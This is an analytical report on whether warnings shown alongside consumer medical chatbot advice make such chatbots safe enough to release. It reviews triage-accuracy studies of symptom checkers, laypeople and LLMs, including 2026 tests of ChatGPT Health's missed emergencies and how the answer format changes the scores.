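# Can Point-of-Use Disclaimers Make Consumer Medical Chatbots Safe Enough to Deploy?

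## What is being decided, and what "safe enough" means

A consumer medical chatbot is an AI system that answers the public's health questions with no clinician in between. Some companies sell chatbots only for health, but many people ask a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude about a rash or a lab result. Current chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn to predict text, which is why they can reply to nearly anything a user types.

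In a typical exchange with a consumer medical chatbot, someone describes a symptom, reads what it may mean and how soon to seek care, and sees a warning that the system can be wrong or is not a doctor. A company about to release the chatbot, or a regulator reviewing it, has to decide whether that warning makes the product safe enough. The warning doesn't change the advice, so it can only help by changing what readers do.

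### How chatbots differ from symptom checkers

Health advice from software is older than LLMs. A symptom checker is an app or website that asks set questions about symptoms, gives the user answers to choose from, and returns possible causes, advice on urgency, or both. With a chatbot, the user leads the conversation and can bring up insurance, side effects or fear of what comes next. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 25 patients keep diaries for four weeks and found that they used LLMs throughout an illness, for comfort and to prepare for talking to clinicians as well as for decisions. The paper describes symptom checkers as too rigid for this range of uses.

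However, a user who leads the conversation may leave out the one fact that matters. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents that ran a full symptom interview first were substantially better at diagnosis than user-guided conversations, the default in most consumer LLMs. The participants reported their own diagnoses, so the reference diagnoses were imperfect, but the result is reason enough not to assume that chatbots have the same error rates as symptom checkers.

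### How many people ask

Several surveys of US adults found that roughly a quarter to a third use AI for health. West Health (2026), a health-care nonprofit working with the pollster Gallup, found that one in four had used AI for health information or advice in the past 30 days, in a survey run from October to December 2025. A March poll by KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, found that 32% had used AI for health in the past year. A later KFF (2026) poll found that 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey from June, found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A survey in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) by OpenAI, which sells a chatbot, found a much higher share, three in five, using AI tools for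 their health or healthcare within three months.

The smaller group of people who use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor matters more for safety, because wrong advice about urgency can lead directly to a wrong decision. This group was 15% of adults in the Pew survey and 16% in KFF's March survey, which asked nearly the same question, or roughly 40 million people. KFF also found that 58% of those who had used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. For many of the rest, the chatbot's advice may have been the last they got, though plenty of their questions were surely minor.

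OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health questions each week.

### Triage, using chest pain at night

Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where. The usual levels, from most to least urgent, are calling an ambulance, same-day care, a routine appointment, and self-care at home.

A 58-year-old man wakes at two in the morning with a tight chest after a heavy dinner. If the tightness is spreading to his arm and he is sweating, he needs an ambulance. These are red flags, meaning symptoms or combinations of symptoms that call for emergency care until shown otherwise. A chatbot that suggests an antacid and a call to the surgery in the morning has under-triaged him, meaning its advice is less urgent than his case requires. If he is having a heart attack, that advice delays his treatment by hours.

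Suppose a 24-year-old woman has a sore spot on her ribs that hurts when she presses it, after a day of moving furniture. Sending her to hospital by ambulance would probably be over-triage, advice more urgent than the case requires. She would lose a night and perhaps a good deal of money, and other patients would wait longer. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a test of how LLMs triage patients, cites research linking crowded emergency departments with delays and worse outcomes. But missing an emergency is worse for the patient, and most clinicians would accept many false alarms over chest pain to avoid missing one heart attack.

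Both examples assume that the relevant facts are known. Often they aren't, so Hua and colleagues add a label for cases in which the right next step is to ask for more information. In May 2026, they typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" into ChatGPT. The reply first suggested sitting down and sipping water, then listed many signs that should prompt a 911 call, and only at the end asked the questions that would have determined which advice applied. Each part was medically sensible, yet a dizzy person would have struggled to find the instruction in it. A symptom checker that returns a single urgency category avoids this particular problem.

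The standard tool for scoring this is the vignette, a written patient case with an agreed correct answer, which researchers can give to both people and systems.

### What counts as a disclaimer

A point-of-use disclaimer is a warning that appears where and when the user reads the advice, rather than in the terms of service. Companies use several kinds of cautionary text, and only some meet this definition.

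| Form | Typical wording | Point-of-use disclaimer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terms of service | "Not intended for diagnosis or treatment" | No |
| Fixed footer | "AI can make mistakes" | Yes |
| Sentence inside the answer | "I'm not a doctor and could be wrong" | Yes |
| Advice to see a doctor | "Please consult a healthcare professional" | Only as boilerplate |
| Safety-netting | "If the pain spreads, call an ambulance" | No |
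| Refusal | "I can't answer medical questions" | No |

OpenAI uses more than one of these. Its fine print, quoted in Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a 'Dedicated Space' for Medical Questions*, states that the service is not "intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". Few people will remember that sentence when they ask a medical question at night. Users see the short footer, and *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes brief warnings of this type as the common practice among LLM products.

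Advice to see a doctor can be either a disclaimer or part of the medical advice. It works as a disclaimer when the chatbot ends every answer with the same sentence, whatever the symptom. When it depends on the symptom ("see someone today about this"), it is triage and can be right or wrong. Safety-netting, which means telling a person which changes should make them seek care sooner, is also part of the advice, since it concerns the illness and a nurse would do the same. A refusal is not a disclaimer, because it leaves no advice to warn about.

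Placement also affects how many health conversations include a warning. OpenAI first gave early testers a separate health area inside ChatGPT, then found that more than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside it. A warning shown only in that area would not have appeared in most of their health conversations.

A disclaimer should change people's reliance on the system, meaning whether they act on its advice. Trust is an attitude, and a person can distrust a chatbot but still follow its advice. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Verification, or checking an answer against another source before acting on it, is one way to achieve this. A warning that makes people discount everything would also do harm, because the man with the spreading chest pain might ignore a correct instruction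 to call an ambulance.

### Safe enough compared with what

Every source of medical advice makes mistakes, including doctors and nurses. So a chatbot is "safe enough" if the people who use it, with its warnings in place, come to no more harm than a stated standard allows. Whether a chatbot qualifies depends on the standard chosen, and several are in use.

The lowest baseline is the user's own judgement, or what the man with chest pain would have done with nobody to ask. The next is a web search, perhaps the most natural choice, since 68% of adults in KFF's March poll had looked for health information through a search engine in the past year. OpenAI also made this comparison in July 2026, when a reporter asked about a Florida man who is suing the company over delayed care for a clot in the lung. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper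 into consumer health*, Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, replied that hundreds of millions of people already go to the internet for health information every day, and that AI can make the answers clearer. But many search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so comparing a chatbot with search is partly comparing one AI system with another.

A nurse phone line is a higher standard, because the nurse asks questions in a set order, hears the caller's breathing, and can stay on the line. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a comparison that is, on paper, more demanding still. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access wrote replies to health conversations, and a separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher, with fewer missed red flags. This is strong evidence about the quality of the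 text, but it doesn't show what a frightened reader does with it, which is what disclaimers are supposed to influence.

The remaining option is to set a fixed limit instead of making a comparison, such as one missed emergency in a hundred. Alexander said the latest GPT-5 models recommended immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, which would meet that limit. There also needs to be a limit on unnecessary escalation, because a chatbot that sent everybody to hospital would miss no emergencies. She gave 99% for avoiding unnecessary escalation as well. It also matters whether the limit is a rate or a count. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users had a true emergency, a 1% miss rate would still mean 3,000 missed emergencies a week.

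A hypothetical example shows how much the choice can affect the verdict. In it, 1,000 people with a real emergency at night use a chatbot that carries a disclaimer, and 150 of them then wrongly stay home.

| Yardstick | Wrongly stay at home, per 1,000 | Is the chatbot safe enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own judgement | 300 | Yes |
| Web search | 250 | Yes |
| Nurse phone line | 100 | No |
| Fixed limit | 50 | No |

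The chatbot is the same in every row. Real users are a mixture of people who would otherwise have called the nurse and people who would have relied on themselves. If a share *x* would have called the nurse, then 300 − 200*x* people per 1,000 would stay at home without the chatbot. That equals the chatbot's 150 when *x* is 0.75. The chatbot therefore reduces missed emergencies overall if *x* is below 0.75 and increases them if *x* is above it.

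### The case for access

This is why the argument from scarce care is strong. Where few people could have reached a nurse, *x* is small and even a mediocre chatbot may be better than what they had. In KFF's March poll, 19% of those who had used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% gave having no regular provider or no appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave the second reason. Other people have a doctor but little time for appointments. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) describes Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70-hour weeks and asks ChatGPT or Copilot whether an ailment is worth taking time off for an appointment.

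OpenAI makes the same case with its own data, but two of its figures need some care. It reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. If conversations were spread evenly over the day, more than six in ten would fall outside those hours anyway. OpenAI also counts more than 580,000 health messages a week from US "hospital deserts", places over 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. The state totals in the same document are for a sample month but add up to only about 555,000, so either the week or the month is probably an error.

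The people with the least access to care are not the most likely to use chatbots for health. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults do so, against 28% of lower-income adults. A chatbot could well be safe enough for an uninsured man at night but worse than the alternative for someone whose insurance includes a nurse line, and both would see the same disclaimer.

Scarcity also makes errors more dangerous, because there is less chance that anyone will catch them. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) covers 15,555 real health conversations from four countries in the Global South, including Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan, and rates roughly one in five as high-risk when the replies are scored in isolation. In Nigeria, about 11% of women's health conversations concerned a dependent, so the person harmed by an error may not be the one who saw the warning. Even at full strength,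 the access argument supports releasing some chatbot, but it doesn't show that a disclaimer is enough protection. The man with no doctor would be better off still with a version that asked him about his arm.

### The steps of the decision

Someone who has to approve or block a release can take the questions in this order:

1. How well do people and symptom checkers judge urgency without a chatbot? This sets the lower yardsticks.
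2. How often do chatbots under-triage and over-triage?
3. Do users notice a warning, believe it, and act differently because of it?
4. Given those answers, how much harm does the disclaimer remove, and how much remains?
5. Is the product a medical device under US law? That turns largely on intended use, the purpose of a product as the law infers it from the seller's claims and conduct. Software as a medical device (SaMD) is software that performs a medical purpose by itself and not as part of a physical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also has a policy of enforcement discretion, a stated choice not to enforce device requirements against some low-risk products that may legally be devices.
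6. Who pays when a user follows bad advice? One test is reasonable reliance, the legal requirement that a person harmed by false information was justified in acting on it.
7. Which safeguards beyond the disclaimer would bring the remaining harm under the chosen yardstick?

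## How accurate symptom checkers and unaided people are

Without a chatbot, many people would rely on their own judgement, a web search or a symptom checker. Researchers have tested all three with vignettes, which allows a comparison, but the scores depend heavily on how the researchers chose, entered and marked the cases.

### How a vignette audit works

Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, set the pattern for most later studies. They compiled 45 short patient cases: 15 emergencies, such as a blood clot in the lung; 15 that needed a doctor but not at once, such as a middle-ear infection; and 15 suitable for self-care, such as a cold. They entered the cases into 23 free symptom checkers and counted how often the advice matched the agreed level of urgency.

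According to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026), two physicians set that level by rating each case separately and then discussing their disagreements. An unrelated researcher typed in the cases.

Many of the cases came from medical textbooks. One describes a 30-year-old man with a sore, swollen eye and includes what a doctor found on examining the eyelid, which nobody would know at home. Clinicians also tend to write vignettes after they know the diagnosis and test results, so the cases are tidier than the complaints people bring.

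The agreed answers are not certain, because physicians sometimes disagree with them. For *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) wrote 48 cases and gave them to 21 primary care physicians, who chose the agreed triage level 91.2% of the time. The physicians were inconsistent about which cases were emergencies and which could wait until later the same day. A tool that matches the agreed answers nine times in ten therefore does about as well as physicians.

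Entering vignettes into symptom checkers also causes problems, because the checkers ask questions that the vignettes don't answer. Clinicians fill these gaps from their own expertise, while laypeople guess or ignore the question. Kopka and Feufel recommend that at least two people enter every case, choose "not sure" when a detail is missing, and record the advice that most of them received as the checker's result.

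The usual score is overall accuracy, the share of cases assigned the right level of care, which can be misleading. With 15 cases at each of the three levels, a tool that always answered "emergency" would catch every emergency but score only 33%. Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. The checkers in the 2015 audit were right on 80% of emergencies, 55% of non-urgent cases and 33% of self-care cases, or 57% overall. If 5% of cases were emergencies, 55% non-urgent and 40% self-care, the same checkers would score about 47%.

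### The early audits

Semigran and colleagues concluded that the checkers were generally too cautious, sending people to a doctor when they could have stayed at home. The share of correct answers ranged from 33% to 78% across products.

By 2020, symptom checkers had become less cautious. Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, ran the same 45 cases as in 2015 through 22 checkers available in 2020. Median overall accuracy changed little, from 59.1% in 2015 to 55.8%, but the median checker recognised only 51.9% of emergencies, down from 85.7%. In 2015 the checkers over-triaged nearly three times as often as they under-triaged, and by 2020 the two errors were almost equally common.

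Part of that fall may come from a change in the products tested, since only eight of the original 15 that gave triage advice were still available. One person, not a native English speaker, also entered all the 2020 cases. However, an Australian audit from the same period also found low detection, with a median of 61.5%. Among checkers able to recommend self-care, 40% of answers to emergencies advised ordinary medical care and only 3% advised staying at home.

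Schmieding and colleagues also found that when a checker put the right diagnosis first, its triage advice was still wrong 38% of the time. Many tests of medical AI measure how well it names illnesses, but a system that does this well may still misjudge how soon someone needs help.

### People on their own, and people with a search engine

In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues (2021) reworded the 45 cases in plain English and gave them to 91 US adults without a professional medical background. Participants got an average of 60.9% right, compared with 58% for the 15 checkers that had given triage advice in 2015. They earned a bonus if they at least matched the checkers' average.

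The checkers recognised 80.6% of emergencies and the laypeople 67.5%. But the checkers also classed 24.7% of self-care cases as emergencies, compared with 4.1% for the laypeople, so some of their advantage in emergencies came from caution. iTriage recommended emergency care every time and got 14 of 43 cases right, fewer than any participant. No participant beat the Harvard Medical School *Family Health Guide*, which got 80% right.

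Based on these figures, the earlier hypothetical, in which 300 of 1,000 people with an emergency at night stay at home when relying on their own judgement, seems about right. At 67.5% detection, 325 would miss the emergency and stay at home that night, including those who decide to see a doctor later in the week.

Searching the web doesn't seem to help people triage. Levine and Mehrotra asked 5,000 US adults to judge one case each, as if it were happening to a close relative, and then to search the internet and judge it again. Participants searched for 12 minutes on average. Their triage accuracy was 74.5% before the search and 74.1% after, although they got slightly better at naming the illness. After searching, 87.2% of participants kept their first triage decision, and those who changed it went from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right.

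Levine and Mehrotra's participants recognised 87.0% of emergencies before searching, but this is higher than 67.5% partly because the scoring was looser, with "see a doctor within a day" counted as correct for an emergency. The figure drops to 57.5% when only an ambulance or the emergency department counts. The strict score is the relevant one for a man with chest pain spreading to his arm.

There is less evidence about nurse phone lines. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, includes only four studies, all of rule-based tools. Two of them treat a nurse's assessment as the correct answer, so they cannot show whether a tool is more accurate than a nurse. Fraser, Crossland and colleagues had measured a 15% rate of unsafe advice for Ada, a widely used symptom checker, and their *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage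 Accuracy* (2023) notes that several studies of nurse triage had found similar or worse rates. If those rates are typical, the nurse line is a less demanding standard than it sounds.

### Why symptom checkers vary so widely

*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of triage. Accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0% for individual symptom checkers, 57.8% to 76.0% for LLMs, and 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. The LLMs were from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generation, so their scores don't describe current models. The averages by level of urgency, with the range across studies in brackets, show where each group is weak.

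| Correct level | Symptom checkers | LLMs | Laypeople |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency | 74.5% (57–100) | 66.7% (50–87) | 67.9% (58–79) |
| Non-urgent care | 69.7% (55–83) | 94.1% (87–100) | 70.8% (68–73) |
| Self-care | 42.1% (0–74) | 10.8% (6–17) | 35.6% (25–47) |

The LLMs' strong middle row partly reflects a habit of telling nearly everyone to see a doctor. They almost never recommended self-care.

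The spread among checkers is somewhat exaggerated because their range runs from the worst product to the best, while the layperson range covers only group averages. But even study averages for checkers range from 25.9% to 88.0%, for several reasons.

Some symptom checkers follow simple rules and others use probabilistic networks, and some developers have far more money than others. A few checkers are designed never to recommend self-care, so they get every self-care case wrong, or a third of the cases in a balanced test set.

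The measurements also differ, probably by as much. One checker, Symptomate, scored from 11.5% to 77.8% in different studies. The study with the lowest average used six levels of urgency, while most used three or four, and having more levels makes a wrong answer more likely. *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* (Meczner, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the symptom-checker company Healthily, argues that accuracy in these audits reflects the person typing as well as the tool. Some developers sponsored studies of their own products. Kopka and colleagues judged that 17 of the 19 studies in the review had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect, most often because they used invented, clear-cut cases.

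Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, replaced the textbook cases with 45 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors about their symptoms, chosen to match the mix of complaints that people enter into symptom checkers. The checkers' average accuracy was 67.8% on these posts and 48.9% on the textbook cases. Drugs.com fell from first place to seventh, and NHS 111, the British health service's online checker, rose from eighth to joint first.

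Only part of the 19-point gap comes from the cases. The textbook scores date from 2020 and the Reddit scores from late 2023 and early 2024, and the researchers counted a Reddit case as solved if either of the two people who entered it got the right answer. The comparison is cleaner for the LLMs, because one person entered both sets of cases in the same week. They scored 57.8% on the textbook cases and 67.6% on the Reddit cases, a gap of about ten points. Laypeople scored about the same on both.

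Few people with an emergency stop to post on Reddit, and the published averages imply that only two of the 45 realistic cases taken from the site were emergencies. Laypeople recognised 78.6% of emergencies in this set, the best figure in the review, but that figure is based on only those two cases.

### What people decide after seeing the advice

In an audit, the tool's advice counts as the patient's decision. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of what people do with that advice. In March 2024, 600 people in Germany each judged whether one of 27 cases from the Reddit set called for emergency care, a doctor or self-care. They then saw advice from either Ada or ChatGPT, assigned at random, and answered again. The table gives the share of correct answers.

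| Cases | Ada: before | Ada: after | ChatGPT: before | ChatGPT: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergency | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Doctor | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Ada helped people judge how urgently they needed care, and nearly all of the benefit came from people realising that a problem could wait. ChatGPT gave no overall benefit because its users became less likely to recognise when self-care was enough, which cancelled out small gains on other cases.

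Most people kept their first answer after seeing the tool's advice, 73% with Ada and 83% with ChatGPT. With Ada, 16% switched to a less urgent option and 11% to a more urgent one. With ChatGPT, 4% switched to a less urgent option and 13% to a more urgent one. Ada alone solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%), and people using it scored slightly lower.

The emergency row is very weak evidence that ChatGPT helps, even though its gain there looks the most impressive. Each group had about 22 people, so ChatGPT's rise from 68.2% to 90.9% means five more correct answers. Neither tool's gain on emergencies was statistically significant. The trial gives much stronger support for claims about avoiding unnecessary visits than for claims about recognizing emergencies such as heart attacks.

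Participants also read a screen of results for a stranger's symptoms. Researchers wrote the ChatGPT prompt, and participants could not ask it anything themselves. The study had no control group that answered twice without advice, so a second look might have changed some answers anyway. But the Ada and ChatGPT groups both had a second look and only one improved, so the difference between them is fairly secure.

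In separate interviews, 24 people used one of the tools while thinking aloud. Some who were already sure of their answer said they wouldn't have consulted anything. Others found ChatGPT's replies too generic. One was confident that a case wasn't urgent but became confused after seeing the most serious possibilities listed first. People in that position tended to settle the conflict by deciding to see a doctor, which may explain why ChatGPT's advice moved the trial participants towards more urgent care.

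### What a tool's score leaves out

Fraser and colleagues divide the use of a symptom checker into four stages: the patient operates the app, the app collects a history, the algorithm produces advice, and the patient interprets it and acts. Vignette audits mostly test the algorithm's advice. Their own study came closer to real use because patients in a Rhode Island emergency department entered their symptoms into Ada while waiting for a doctor. A research assistant later typed the same information into the other tools. Across 37 cases, Ada's advice was unsafe in 14%, the WebMD checker's in 19%, GPT-4's in 22% and GPT-3.5's in 41%. Ada and GPT-4 differ by three patients, too few to rank them on safety. Ada was too cautious in 24% of cases, against 3% for GPT-4.

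A symptom checker's accuracy may also depend on who enters the symptoms. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (2025) reports 91% accuracy on real cases that health services had once triaged wrongly, which is a hard and sensible test. But physicians entered the cases, and a physician is likely to pick out the detail that matters.

Newer studies with real patients often recruit them in hospital. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* (Önler, Serin and Caglar, 2026) compared an app with professional triage in 2,274 walk-in emergency patients. *Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial among similar patients, but it studied how they and their doctors interacted. Both studies included only people who had already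 decided to seek care, so they missed anyone who stayed home after reading reassuring advice.

Small test sets also make it hard to tell whether a tool meets a fixed limit, such as one missed emergency in a hundred. A tool that misses 18% of emergencies would still get all 15 in the standard set right about one time in twenty, since 0.82¹⁵ is roughly 0.05. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a tool would need to get about 300 emergencies right in a row. Vignettes that have been public since 2015 are a poor source for those 300, because an LLM's training data may include them and their answers.

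Even a precise score would leave open whether the tool fails on the same cases as its users. Suppose 1,000 people have an emergency, 325 of them would miss it on their own, and a tool misses 200, for a score of 80%. If all 200 are among the 325, the tool can correct at most 125 people and misleads nobody who was right. If all 200 are among the other 675, it can correct all 325 but falsely reassures 200 people who would have called for help. In the 2021 comparison, Schmieding and colleagues found little or no relation between the cases that were hard for checkers and those that were hard for people, so the actual overlap is probably between these extremes.

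## How often chatbots misjudge urgency

Since January 2026, several teams have published estimates of how often chatbots miss emergencies, ranging from zero to nearly 100%. They mostly tested LLMs newer than the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generation. Much of the variation comes from which emergencies the researchers chose and how they let the chatbot answer.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health section inside ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at the Mount Sinai health system in New York began the tests reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, which ranged from a sore throat to a diabetic emergency. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added vital signs, examination findings and lab results, making 60 vignettes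 in all. Three physicians placed each vignette at one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. The team accepted only one level as correct for half the vignettes, and either of two neighbouring levels for the rest, which were borderline.

The team ran every vignette under 16 conditions, which combined four factors: the patient's race (Black or White), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether a friend or relative played the symptoms down, and whether something such as a lack of insurance stood in the way of care. This produced 960 responses. Each prompt told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to answer with one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. The table shows the results for the vignettes with one right answer.

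| Correct level | Responses | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 64.8% error rate in the top row is less serious than it sounds. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health sent none of these patients to the emergency department and mostly suggested things like booking an appointment. One scenario, a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, accounts for 31 of the 83 errors, and few people would blame a chatbot for suggesting a doctor in that case. The effect of test results is more worrying. ChatGPT Health correctly told people to stay at home in 65.6% of responses when it had test results but in only 4.7% when it did not, and most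 people asking at home have none.

Reassurance from a friend or relative made a significant difference only in the borderline cases. There the recommended level shifted in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) when the prompt included such a remark and in 8 of 240 (3.3%) when it didn't, a fourfold difference. The published odds ratio is larger, at 11.7, because the statistical model compares each case with itself, which raises the figure when some cases shift easily and others hardly at all. Few of the shifts can have made the advice clearly too relaxed, since only three of the 480 borderline answers fell below the range the physicians accepted. The patient's race and gender and the obstacles to care had no significant effect.

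ChatGPT Health is also supposed to show people at high risk a banner with a suicide crisis line number. The team tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario, where the person had already identified a method, the banner appeared all 16 times when the message contained only symptoms and history, and never when it also contained lab results and vital signs.

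Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, as saying that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts support only the weaker claim that the alerts had almost no relation to the danger. They appeared in 17% of responses when the person had a method in mind and in 20% when they didn't. In their replies to the journal's reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues called the alerts unpredictably inconsistent, which fits the data better and is still a serious flaw in a safety feature.

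### What the 52% rests on

Only four of the 60 vignettes had the emergency department as the single right answer. Two describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Each pair has one version with test results and one without. Testing each vignette under 16 experimental conditions produced 64 responses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of them, including 28 for the asthma vignettes.

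One reviewer objected that the 16 conditions made the test look larger than it was, because they rarely changed the answer. A rough calculation supports this. Treating the 64 responses as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 64% for the miss rate. But responses to the same vignette tended to agree, with 15 of 16 wrong for one and none of 16 for another. The usual correction divides the number of responses by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of responses per vignette and *ρ* measures how alike they are. Here *m* is 16 and *ρ* is about 0.6, so the 64 responses carry about as much information as six independent responses, and the interval widens to roughly 12% to 91%.

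When the team revised the paper, it added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis, and a tear in the wall of the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. With the added cases included, it missed 17% of emergencies. The man whose chest pain is spreading to his arm is closer to these textbook cases than to the asthma case, in which a 36-year-old has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times.

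In the asthma version with test results, the patient's oxygen is slightly low and the carbon dioxide in the blood is raised, which the team treated as a sign that breathing may soon fail. ChatGPT Health noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and in 13 of 16 responses it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

### How the answer format changes the score

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same 60 vignettes through six general-purpose models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only the basic condition, in which the patient is a White man with no reassuring relative and no obstacle to care, and ran each vignette twice per format.

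In the original format, the models received the Mount Sinai prompt word for word. For the free-text format, an LLM reworded each vignette as a patient might write it, a physician checked that the rewording preserved the facts and the urgency, and the models replied in ordinary prose. Two LLM judges then converted each reply to a letter. In the forced-letter format, the models saw the same reworded vignettes but had to reply with a single letter. The table shows how many responses to the four emergency vignettes were not urgent enough.

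| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, 16 conditions | Six models, original format | Six models, free text | Six models, forced letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| DKA, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
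| All four | 51.6% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

The free-text counts are those of the first judge. The second judge was a little more lenient, and the 50% combines the two.

Every free-text miss was advice that the judges placed at the 24-to-48-hour level. For DKA without test results, the typical reply told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, to get seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. When the models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they all chose the emergency department. Much of the increase from 21% to 50% therefore probably comes from reducing conditional advice to a single letter, though the models answered separately in each format and may have given different advice.

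The safety of the conditional reply depends on the reader. A physician who checked a sample of the replies rated 20 of 23 as safe, including two from these emergency vignettes. The reply gives good instructions to a patient who has a ketone meter and reads to the end, but a patient who stops at "get seen today" may go to bed. The dizzy person in the earlier ChatGPT example similarly had to search for the instruction.

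The format effect can also go in the opposite direction. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three models chose the emergency department in no more than 6 of 25 runs when they had to answer with a letter, but in all 25 when they wrote freely. The researchers concluded in the first version of their paper that natural conversation corrects triage failures, but they withdrew that general claim in the current version.

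The answers counted as correct are also open to dispute. The symptom-only asthma vignette kept its emergency label after the team removed the measurements that made it alarming, and the physician who checked the replies disagreed that a patient who can speak in full sentences needs the emergency department. If that physician is right, the case counted as the most frequently missed emergency in the Mount Sinai test was not an emergency.

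However, the asthma vignette with test results still counts against ChatGPT Health. The six models got it right every time in the original format, while ChatGPT Health usually got it wrong. Across all 60 vignettes, the models scored 81.8% in that format and ChatGPT Health scored 80.0%. ChatGPT Health was therefore about as accurate as the models overall, but worse on one of the cases where an error matters most.

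### Why the real-world rate is unknown

We can't convert these percentages into a rate for actual users without knowing which emergencies people bring to a chatbot. Suppose a share *w* of them develop slowly and look mild at first, like the asthma and DKA cases, and the rest are textbook emergencies that the chatbot always catches. ChatGPT Health's overall miss rate would then be 51.6% × *w*, which is 17% if a third of emergencies are of the slow kind and 5% if a tenth are. Nobody has published *w*, and Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal that they had no data on real use.

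They argued that their figure is probably a lower bound because their vignettes were complete and well organised, unlike real messages. This is plausible for missing facts but less clear for wording, because the six models did slightly better on the patient's wording than on the original when both versions required a letter as the answer (84.4% against 81.8% over all the vignettes). The reworded vignettes still contained every fact, though, and a frightened person may leave some out.

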